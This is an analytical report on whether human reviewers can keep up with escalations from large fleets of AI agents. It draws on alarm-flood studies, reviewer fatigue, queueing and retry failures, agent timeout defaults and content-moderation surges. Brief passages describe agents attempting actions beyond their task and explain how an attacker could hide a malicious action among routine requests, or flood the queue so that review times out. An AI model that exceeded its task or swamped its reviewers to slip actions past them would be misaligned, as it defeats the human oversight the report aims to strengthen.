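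Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Chemical Processing reported that the average time per alarm rose from 19 seconds at the lowest rate to almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. The operators still answered high- and medium-priority alarms about as fast as at lower rates by spending less time on low-priority alarms, which made up 80% of the total.

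The slowdown from 19 to 26 seconds per alarm may have overloaded the operators. Thirty alarms take 570 seconds at the faster rate, which just fits into ten minutes, but 780 seconds at the slower one. Some of the 26 seconds may have been time an alarm spent waiting, in which case the operators slowed down by less than seven seconds per alarm.

A similar slowdown would greatly lengthen the backlog in the fleet of 10,000 agents. When 500 of them escalate at once, 16 reviewers who take six minutes per escalation clear the backlog in 8 hours 14 minutes. If the reviewers slowed in the same proportion as the operators, to about 8 minutes 12 seconds per escalation, they would finish 117 escalations an hour instead of 160. Ordinary escalations would take up 100 of those, so the backlog would last about 29 hours. This is only an illustration, since judging an agent's request differs from answering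 a pipeline alarm.

Reviewers may also speed up under pressure. If the 16 reviewers cut each review to four minutes, the backlog would clear in about three and a half hours. This would appear as an improvement in a queueing calculation even if many of the faster decisions were wrong. The pipeline operators saved time where it mattered least, but they had reliable priority labels. Five hundred escalations from one faulty update might all carry the same label, so reviewers would have no obvious place to save time.

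An experiment by Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, suggests that removing irrelevant alarms, the usual remedy for a flood, helps mainly by reducing the rate at which alarms appear. People had to pick out target alarms from others, with alarms appearing every one, four or eight seconds. The rate affected how well they detected the targets, but the proportion of alarms that were targets (2%, 6% or 10%) did not.

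Security guards may have the same difficulty. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues modeled how nuisance alarms affect the guards of a protected site and found that even low rates could create a queue that delayed the detection of real intruders. Analyses that leave out the operator's performance are therefore too optimistic.

### Approving what agents do

A person reviewing agents' actions can keep up with almost any rate of requests by approving everything. Overload is therefore more likely to show up as mistaken approvals than as slower reviews.

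The most direct measurement is Anthropic's test, in which only 13.6% of paid developers refused a dangerous command. The developers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may not explain the whole drop, since people who saw many prompts may have worked differently from the start. Even early in a session, the developers let through about 83% of dangerous commands, so a lighter load would have solved only a small part of the problem. They were also working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

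Ordinary use of Claude Code gives a similar impression. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts earlier in 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole pieces of work. A plan may contain more to object to than a single command. It also comes up less often and tells the user what the agent intends to achieve.

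Permission prompts often leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. It might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script would do. More time would not help much with such a prompt unless the reviewer used it to open the script.

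The developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. A company that treats quick approvals as evidence that reviewers trust its agents could therefore be mistaking fatigue or time pressure for trust.

People do better in some settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents tried to do more than their task required. Participants who ruled on the actions as they came up approved 96 of 238 such attempts, or 40%, compared with the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, although the tasks and the actions were different. A staffing plan therefore can't safely rely on a single accuracy figure, and a company would have to measure its own reviewers on its own requests.

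### Reviewing agents' code

Developers also review agents' code, usually as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they are added to the main program. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, with similar review times. Reviewers were somewhat stricter with agents at that stage.

Reviewers seem to become less strict with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The share of reviews that gave approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. (These rates are much lower than 83.8% because many reviews only comment, and one pull request can receive several before someone accepts it.) Comments on particular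 lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time is probably waiting, so reviewers may have spent less time on each review while their queue grew longer.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, and some evidence supports this. Approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it tracked the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But all the main agents received updates in those months, and nobody measured whether the agents' code improved. The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

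The best evidence against a loss of quality comes from a software company that set out to double its output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Yet the share of accepted changes that the company had to reverse or repair did not rise.

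Automated review spread over the same period and soon covered more pull requests than people did, so it may have caught errors they missed. Some errors may also not have appeared before the study ended. Even so, the result shows that less visible scrutiny does not always lead to more known faults. The load at this company doubled over months, which gave it time to adapt, while reviewers in a correlated failure may have only minutes.

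### Two models of overloaded reviewers

The results in the two preceding parts come from observing people. Two papers from 2026 instead calculate what would happen if reviewers behaved in a particular way.

*Queue & AI* assumes that reviewers behave rationally. A reviewer glances at an AI system's draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error, which would cost *K* if it escaped. Checking removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, the reviewer's skill, so a further hour of checking initially saves money at a rate of κ*K*π. It also delays everything else in the queue, at a cost of θ per hour. Checking is worthwhile only while the saving exceeds the cost, which means that the reviewer should ignore any draft whose risk is below

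$$\pi^{*} = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}.$$

When the queue is congested, θ rises and so does the threshold. In the paper's worked example, where κ and *K* are both 2, θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316 and the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it. Drafts above the threshold also get less attention. If time is measured in hours, a draft with a 40% chance of error gets about 40 minutes of checking in the calmer case and 6 minutes in the congested one.

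The number of drafts per hour is the same in both cases. Congestion rises because more of the drafts are risky and take longer to check, though the team is still busy only 62% of the time. The model describes a steady flow of work, so it doesn't predict how far the threshold would move if 500 requests arrived at once. It suggests that telling reviewers to be careful may achieve little while delay is harmful. If agents can wait safely, θ is lower and careful review has less of a downside.

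*Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes in its simulation that reviewers tire. An automated guard gives each agent action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation uses 125 agent actions, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked.

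| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in all three cases because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests and the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 routine actions.

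The paper states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and that no human study supports them. Anthropic's test suggests that the curve starts far too high. The model's reviewer starts out perfect and still catches 20% when exhausted, whereas the paid developers caught about 17% when they had seen few prompts. If reviewers are that weak from the start, sending them fewer requests will improve their performance only slightly, and every dangerous action the guard no longer escalates will go through unchecked. The model's case for escalating less is stronger where fresh reviewers are known to perform well.

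The model's reviewer also never recovers, even after a break, so the model applies better to a long shift than to a flood of alarms and approval requests that reaches rested people.

### Long quiet periods

Reviewers can also fail because too little happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s, after the British air force asked why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second and report the rare times it jumped two steps. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

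People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The share of targets made no difference in the alarm experiment by Stanton et al., but that experiment compared a much narrower range, from 2% to 10%. Dangerous requests from a well-built fleet could be far rarer than one in a hundred.

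Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate people to check it carefully, because they must keep making an effort over output that is almost always correct. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, a company might then rationally delay adopting a better system, go without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

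The pay needed to make checking worthwhile for reviewers could rise as errors become rarer. As a simplified example, suppose that checking an item properly takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and that the company notices a skipped check only when an error gets through, in which case it withholds the pay for that item. If one item in 100 contains an error, a reviewer who skips the check loses the pay 1% of the time, so the pay must be at least $100 per item. If one item in 1,000 contains an error, the pay must be at least $1,000.

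No company would pay that, and many people stay careful for much less because they fear losing their jobs or take pride in their work. Bastani and Cachon's argument is theoretical, and they doubt that professional norms are enough. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check. A common cause can undermine this remedy by making agents fail at tasks they normally do well.

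### When a flood follows months of quiet

Correlated failures combine the two problems. Suppose a fleet produces 500 dangerous requests a year. If they are independent, reviewers see more than one a day on average and are regularly reminded what to look for. If all 500 come from a single faulty update, reviewers may go 364 days without seeing one, with little reason to expect danger and nothing to lose by approving quickly. Then they must judge 500 dangerous requests in a day, at the pace that slowed the pipeline operators.

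In quiet periods, a control-room operator with one alarm every ten minutes may be bored, whereas 16 reviewers who share 100 escalations an hour are busy more than 60% of the time. But the reviewers lack practice with dangerous requests, and their routine work may prepare them less well than idleness would, because it trains them to approve.

Correlation gives reviewers one advantage, because a fault shared by 500 requests has to be recognised only once. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing the fault in any one request, as in the long sessions of Anthropic's test. Sixteen reviewers would finish 32 requests in the first 12 minutes, with about an 81% chance that at least one of them noticed. This assumes that their chances are independent, but a request that looks harmless to one reviewer may look harmless to all of them. The reviewer who notices also needs a quick way to warn the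 others. The Baidu representative who asked a reporter for a vehicle number while at least 100 cars stood still in Wuhan had apparently not been warned.

No published experiment seems to have had people review agents' requests through a long quiet period and then face a flood of them. The argument that the effects of the quiet period and the flood add up is based on separate studies of each, most of which used simpler tasks.

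### What training and better displays can do

Companies could train people for floods of alarms and give them better screens. The pipeline experiments support the case for experience. Chemical Processing reports that professional operators also repeated part of the students' test. The two groups performed about the same at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. Watching both groups only on calm days would not have revealed this difference. Years of practice probably explain much of it, though people who were bad at the job may also have left.

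The evidence on whether better displays help is mixed. Grouping alarms by priority improved the students' performance by about 40% at the highest alarm rate, according to Automation World. Buddaraju found a smaller improvement among the professionals, which could have been due to chance. One reason may be that only 5% of the professionals' alarms were high priority, compared with a third of the students', so the grouping had fewer urgent alarms to highlight. Buddaraju also cites a 2005 industry study in which operators with a better-designed interface took 41% less time to deal with events such as leaks and power failures.

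Operators can feel less overloaded without controlling the plant any better. In another simulator experiment, described by Chemical Processing, a redesigned alarm system substantially reduced operators' reported workload, but the plant burned off about as much material as before. Automation that put the plant into a safe holding state reduced both the workload and the amount of material burned. The equivalent for a fleet of agents would be to make the agents safer while they wait for review, which better screens for reviewers cannot do.

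None of these gains would let operators keep up with a large flood. At 26 seconds per alarm, two operators could have answered about 50 of the 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, or about 100 if they had worked twice as fast. Practice could still help operators recognise sooner that the alarms have a common cause and shut the unit down, but floods are too rare for staff to learn this on the job, so companies would have to teach it through drills.

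## What agents do while they wait for an answer

Even with well-trained reviewers, some agents in the shock of 500 escalations wait three hours for a decision. The company decides in advance what agents do while they wait. An agent can stop and hold its position, retreat to a safer state, ask again, or go ahead once a time limit passes. Each option has drawbacks, and each can make the queue longer under some conditions.

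### Stopping in place

Pausing is the simplest choice and often the safest for a single agent, because an action it has not taken does no harm. The only drawback for the company is the delay, which may be minor if the agent sorts invoices.

A stopped agent makes the overload worse when it occupies something others need. A car may block a road, and a software agent may hold a lock on a shared file. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of robotaxis that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, bunched together in narrow streets and unable to clear the road. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped near a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi away by hand. The collection comes largely from news reports and officials' complaints, so it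 shows what can go wrong but not how often.

A car stuck behind a stopped one may also send its own request. If every two stopped cars caused, on average, one more to stop and ask, the contagion formula 1/(1 − *R*), with *R* = 0.5, would give a factor of two, and 500 escalations would become 1,000. Smith noticed in images from the San Francisco power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles every car as a separate case. A reviewer who handles requests strictly in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until another car gets an answer.

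### Retreating to a safer state

A car can pull onto the shoulder or into a car park instead of stopping where it is. A software agent can save its work, release its locks and turn to tasks that need no approval. Retreating like this requires working equipment and somewhere to go, but it makes a long wait much less harmful.

Vehicle engineers call the state in which a car ends a trip it can't or shouldn't continue a "minimal risk condition". Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that this is only the least risky state available at the time and may still be unsafe. Tandon and colleagues report that during severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as designed and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Safe places to stop can also run out when many cars need one at once because of a common cause.

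Returning from a retreat creates work for reviewers. After a fully automated vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, European Union rules let it leave that condition only once its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone. A stricter international standard requires human involvement every time. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons for such a stop. The operator has to work out which reason applies and what surrounds the car, then choose between sending it back into traffic, moving it slowly elsewhere and leaving it where it is. If each of the 500 agents needed one six-minute review for its original question and another for its return, the backlog would last about 16 and a half hours instead of a little over eight.

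### When a stop counts as safe

In a post published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), Bryant Walker Smith argues that stopping in traffic should not normally count as reaching a safe condition. Under the levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body, a level 3 system may rely on a human driver to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, while a level 4 system must do so alone. But SAE's definition lets that condition vary with what the system is still able to do. A system that can only stop in its lane therefore always reaches the condition, which would make it level 4 and leave no systems at level 3.

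Smith proposes separating the condition a system can reach from the condition people should expect it to reach. The minimum he proposes people should expect is a stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or a part of the vehicle outside the system prevents it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, a stop in the lane meets this standard because a fully working system could do no better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can manage, but it still fails the standard because the car itself could have reached the shoulder.

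Smith wrote that a car belongs at level 4 automation if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help, but arguably at level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. On this view, a slow reviewer does not excuse the stop, because neither the road nor a mechanical problem caused it. A company would therefore have to design its cars to handle late answers.

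He concedes that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the car, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Standards bodies have not adopted his floor. The standard from ISO (2024) distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder but treats both as ways to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the United Nations' draft reporting rules, notes that the rules do not define an unsafe place or require a report when a car reaches the condition in one.

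### Asking again

An agent can repeat an unanswered request with almost no effort, but the repeats can add a great deal of work for its reviewers. If the 500 agents ask again every ten minutes, they send 3,000 requests an hour to a team that can finish 160. The rate falls as agents get answers, but few get one in the first hour.

Merging the duplicates solves this, provided software does it. If reviewers had to recognise and close each copy, at 30 seconds apiece, the 3,000 copies would take 25 hours of work every hour. There are only 16 reviewers, and ten are busy with ordinary escalations. The other six would have to close each copy in about seven seconds to keep up, which would leave no time for the 500 questions.

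The oversight process itself causes some repeat escalations. In *SARC*'s published loop, an order goes back through the same checks after a manager amends it. An order reduced from €80,000 to €60,000 would still exceed the €50,000 threshold and escalate again.

### Overloads that outlast their trigger

In computer systems, retried requests can keep a queue full long after the event that filled it has ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 likely cases, most of them severe. Retries sustained more than half of these cases.

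The researchers also caused such a failure on purpose, in a database running on three servers. It was handling about 6,200 requests a second from a client that retried up to four times if no answer came within three seconds. They cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600. The database had not recovered when the run ended about seven minutes later. In other runs it did recover, when the cut lasted nine seconds, when the cut was 78%, or when the normal load was 30% lower. A company that handles one surge well therefore can't assume it will handle a slightly larger one.

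Huang and colleagues derive a limit below which this cannot happen:

$$\text{normal load} < \frac{\text{normal capacity}}{\text{largest factor by which repeats multiply the load}}.$$

The full version also allows for overload that slows the servers themselves. Suppose each agent in the example asks up to four times and every copy takes a full review. The limit is then 160 / 4 = 40 escalations an hour, and the fleet sends 100. The company would need more than 40 reviewers to bring the fleet below the limit. If agents could repeat their requests indefinitely, no team would be large enough. A fleet above the limit may still survive many shocks, but it isn't guaranteed to.

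Erlang C can't reveal this danger because the standard queueing model behind it has no metastable state, as Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. In that model, a system either works through its backlog or is permanently overloaded. When they added retries to a simulated server running at 95% of its capacity, a 200-second spike filled the queue, which was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended. Reducing new arrivals by about a sixth let the server recover quickly.

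During the congestive collapse of October 2025, AWS engineers had no established recovery procedure and did not start limiting incoming work until 1 hour 49 minutes after repairing the original fault.

### Which remedies work

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared remedies on software that runs language models, which agents call at every step. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. The client gave up on a call after two minutes and retried up to three times. Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. With retries, each call became four, so the load stayed at 2.4 times capacity, and no call made in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer in time. Under the same retry rule, the team of 16 reviewers, normally busy 62.5% of the time, would face 2.5 times its capacity.

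The table gives the results for one of the three models tested, with retries allowed.

| Remedy | Service recovered within 12 minutes | Calls from the surge answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | About half |
| Limit retries to 10% of first attempts | Yes | About half |
| Refuse calls once 100 are waiting or running | Yes | 41% |
| Pass on 100 calls at a time, newest first, and drop abandoned ones | Yes | 93–94% |
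| Attach each retry to the original call | Yes | All, nearly half of them late |

Cancelling abandoned calls was not enough to restore service on any of the models. A repeated call went to the back of the queue and typically reached the front less than half a second before the client gave up again. An agent that withdraws its escalation and submits a new one every ten minutes could lose its place in the same way.

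For escalations, attaching repeats to the original is the best of these remedies, because a company presumably wants every question answered. For this to work, all copies must carry the same identifier, which OpenAI's standard client library did not supply by default in the test. The original must also stay in the queue, because when the software cancelled abandoned calls immediately, repeats had nothing to join and service did not recover.

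Longer intervals between repeats also help. All three models recovered from a smaller surge despite retries, probably because the backlog cleared in less than a minute and the client waited two minutes before retrying. By that reasoning, agents in the shock of 500 would need to wait more than three hours before asking again, which is hardly different from asking once.

### Comparing the wait with the reversibility window

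An agent that neither repeats its request nor waits forever needs a time limit and a default action to take when the limit passes. *SARC* bases the limit on the reversibility window, the time before an action becomes harder to undo. Its test compares this window with the expected wait for a reviewer, calculated with Erlang C. If the wait is longer, the company has to add reviewers, change which actions are escalated, block the action outright or deny it by default. The test lets a company use measurements to check its claim that a person oversees the agents.

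With 16 reviewers, the expected wait is 3.4 seconds, well within the 600-second window. But the formula assumes independent arrivals, and no choice of arrival rate makes it work in a surge. A month that contains one shock averages 100.7 escalations an hour, and at that rate the expected wait is still under 4 seconds. In the hour of the shock, 600 escalations arrive, which exceeds capacity, so the formula gives no finite wait, although the last of the 500 escalations from the shock actually waits about three hours.

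A better test for a surge is how many simultaneous escalations the team could start on within the window. The 16 reviewers could start on 33, so any common cause that makes more than a third of one percent of the fleet escalate at once exceeds their capacity.

What the window measures also depends on whether the agent has already acted. It is the time the company has to undo a completed action or, when the action is still pending, as with the purchase orders that *SARC* describes, the time the order can wait.

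*SARC* requires denial if no one has answered when the window closes, and its loop then ends the agent's run. This sheds load effectively. In the shock, more than 460 orders would lapse after ten minutes, and if they left the queue, the reviewers would be back to normal in about half an hour. But those orders would not go through, and if staff restarted all the tasks at once, the surge would return.

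### Proceeding when time runs out

Letting agents proceed after the time limit also empties the queue, and it keeps the work moving. *SARC* rejects this default because it would make the rule that triggers an escalation meaningless under load. An attacker could also get past review by sending so many requests that the limit expires. And agents that proceed reach their next question sooner than agents that stop, so a faulty fleet may keep adding to the queue.

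Denial is safe only if doing nothing is safe, however, and a car at a dark junction shows that it may not be. The choice depends on the cost of delay per hour *c*, the expected time to a decision *t*, the probability *p* that the action is harmful, and the harm *H*. Reviewers also miss things, so let *r* be the share of harmful actions they catch. Waiting is worth its cost when

$$r\,p\,H > c\,t.$$

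Suppose that delaying a purchase order costs €20 an hour and a harmful order loses €50,000. If one escalated order in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 80% of those, review prevents an average of €40 of harm per order. On a normal day an answer takes about six minutes, which costs €2, so the agent should wait. It should proceed without an answer only if it expects the answer to take more than two hours, because the delay would then cost more than €40.

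In the shock of 500, about 190 agents at the back of the queue face a longer wait than that. If a company had programmed this rule into its agents, these 190 would proceed, and the company would expect to lose 190 × €50, or €9,500.

### How a common cause changes the answer

The estimate of one in 1,000 comes from isolated cases. When agents escalate because of a common cause, a different estimate applies to every waiting agent. The table applies the same formula to two causes that could each make 500 agents escalate.

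| Reason for the escalation | Chance that an order is harmful | Harm prevented by review, per order | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated doubt | 1 in 1,000 | €40 | 2 hours |
| A supplier's new order form | 1 in 100,000 | €0.40 | 72 seconds |
| An update that corrupts quantities | 1 in 2 | €20,000 | About 6 weeks |

If the corrupting update caused the shock, about 95 of the 190 orders that went ahead would be harmful, and the company would lose about €4.75 million. The rule fails because the shock makes proceeding far more dangerous while also lengthening the wait, which makes the rule favour proceeding. Waiting would still be better even if tired reviewers caught only 5% of the harmful orders, because review would prevent €1,250 of harm per order and the delay would cost at most about €64.

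Holding every order can be just as wrong. If the new order form caused the shock, delaying all 500 orders would cost about €16,000 and prevent about €200 of harm. The power cut in San Francisco was probably closer to this case, since Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the company has not published how often an assistant told a car not to go. Any estimate for a single car would also understate the harm from delay, because stopped cars held up ambulances, buses and one another.

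A single agent can't tell which situation it is in, because its own order looks the same in both. The evidence is in the queue, where hundreds of similar requests arrive together. A sensible default would depend on how many similar escalations are waiting. Above some number, agents would hold any action that is hard to undo until a person has examined a few of the cases and re-estimated *p*. They could still take actions that are easy to reverse, but only if those actions can still be undone after the three hours or more that an answer takes in a surge.

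## Relaxing human review during a surge: content moderation

A company can also shorten the queue by sending fewer decisions to people. Large social media platforms did this in 2019, 2020 and 2023, when they had more posts to check than moderators could handle, and some published figures on the results.

### How software and moderators share the work

In spring 2023, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Software therefore has to make nearly all the decisions. A classifier, a program that learns from posts people have already judged, scores each new post by how likely it is to break the rules. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as two fixed thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the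 lower one, and sends the rest to human moderators. The moderators' decisions then help train the classifier.

A platform that runs short of moderators can keep both thresholds and let posts wait longer. It can instead raise the lower threshold, which leaves more doubtful posts up without review, or reduce the upper one, which lets the software remove more posts by itself. These options correspond to making an agent wait, letting it proceed or denying its request.

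### Christchurch, March 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the company's own account, reports that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. By then people had copied it. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook's software blocked 1.2 million copies at upload, but about 300,000 more got through and were removed later. Some users had edited the video to evade detection, and others had filmed it from a screen. Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions.

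The original broadcast did not trigger Facebook's classifiers, which had seen few examples like it. Rosen explained that a more sensitive classifier might not have helped, because if it flagged thousands of harmless videos of people playing computer games, reviewers could miss the real attack among them.

Copies of the shooting video reached YouTube as fast as one a second. Normally, YouTube's software flags a video and a moderator decides what to do with it. A few hours into the crisis, YouTube began removing everything the software flagged without waiting for a moderator. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, confirmed this in WPSU's interview *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019). The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, a reprinted Washington Post report, adds that YouTube also switched off the tool for searching recent uploads. Mohan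 acknowledged that the software deleted many harmless videos too, but YouTube gave no count of these mistakes. He told news organisations to appeal if they lost legitimate coverage.

The speed of review probably mattered more than the total hours it took. If a moderator needed one minute per video, one upload a second would keep 60 moderators busy, and Google had said it was hiring up to 10,000. The true load was higher because the software also flagged videos that were not copies, but a shortage of people still may not have been the main problem. While a copy waited for review, viewers could watch it and make more copies, which added to the queue.

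### Spring 2020

A year later, the platforms lost moderators instead. Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and YouTube also had far fewer reviewers available.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes how the company let software remove more videos without human review when it had fewer moderators. The alternative was to limit removals to what the remaining moderators could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

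The table compares the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly normal, with the second. The figures for YouTube's removals come from MyJoyOnline, those for its appeals and reinstatements from The Verge Today, and those for Facebook and Instagram from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*.

| Measure | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
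| YouTube: videos removed | About 6 million | Over 11 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | Over 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated | About 41,000 | Over 160,000 |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Instagram: action on child nudity and sexual exploitation | About 1 million | 479,000 |

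Facebook's results differed by category because its software was better at some than at others. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) attributes the rise in action on hate speech to better detection in several languages. He blames the shortage of reviewers for the falls in action on suicide, self-injury and child exploitation content, which Facebook relied heavily on people to find. He says the company still dealt with the most harmful posts first.

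### Wrongful removals and missed harm

YouTube reinstated half of the videos whose owners appealed, up from one in four before. The 160,000 reinstatements were about 1.5% of removals, but the owners of more than 97% of the removed videos never appealed. The true error rate probably lies between 1.5% and 50%, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. In a normal quarter, moderators clear millions of videos that the software has flagged, so the software could have made far more than 160,000 mistakes once it decided alone. Each mistake often had small consequences. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that two thirds of the removed videos had ten views or fewer. YouTube also usually didn't issue a penalty strike for a video that no person had reviewed.

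Facebook's mistakes are harder to count because it often could not offer appeals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that in the first quarter Instagram restored 690 posts it had removed as terrorist content, but only 70 in the second, when it processed no appeals. Removals fell by only about an eighth, so most of the drop probably reflects mistakes that nobody corrected. On Facebook itself, the company restored 533,000 posts without any appeal, or 6% of those it had removed as terrorist content.

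The best evidence of missed harm comes from Instagram's recovery. The number of suicide and self-injury posts it acted on returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). If users posted such material at a steady rate, Instagram missed about a million posts in the second quarter. This estimate is rough because some of the posts counted in the third quarter may have been older, and these counts can change a lot for other reasons. On Facebook, for example, the count had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million before the first full quarter of the pandemic.

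Facebook also stopped estimating how many views violent or sexual posts received, because it prioritized removing harmful posts over some of its measurement. The shortage of reviewers therefore made some errors both more likely and harder to measure.

### More posts or fewer moderators

A surge in demand and a loss of staff both lengthen the queue, but a company can wait for a surge to pass. In the fleet of 10,000 agents, 16 reviewers clear a surge of 500 extra escalations in about eight hours. If half the reviewers go home instead, the other eight finish 80 escalations an hour while 100 arrive, so the backlog grows by 480 a day until the others return. To bring the chance that an escalation has to wait back to about 6%, the company would have to cut escalations from 100 an hour to about 40. This 60% cut is larger than the 50% loss of staff because a smaller team needs proportionally more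 spare capacity.

The software was also less reliable after Christchurch than in 2020. In 2020 fewer people were available to check its decisions, but most posts were of familiar kinds. The Christchurch video was unlike those the software had been trained on, and it appeared in hundreds of altered versions. Giving software more authority is riskier when the event that fills the queue also makes the software less accurate.

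Meta, Facebook's parent company, faced another surge in demand after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. It let its classifiers remove posts from Israel and Gaza at lower levels of confidence, according to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In one of two decisions that the board overturned, software removed a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Software then rejected the user's appeal. No person was involved at either stage, and an appeal offers little protection if the system that made the mistake also judges the appeal.

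The change was supposed to be temporary, but Meta had not reversed it by 11 December, more than nine weeks later, according to The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts*. A company that relaxes review in an emergency should therefore decide at the start when the change will expire.

In January 2025, Meta said it would scale back automated scanning to focus on serious violations, because scanning for every kind had caused too many mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta now uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is confident they are harmless. This saves reviewers' time without removing more posts, though any harmful post that a model clears by mistake stays up.

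### A threshold that moves with the backlog

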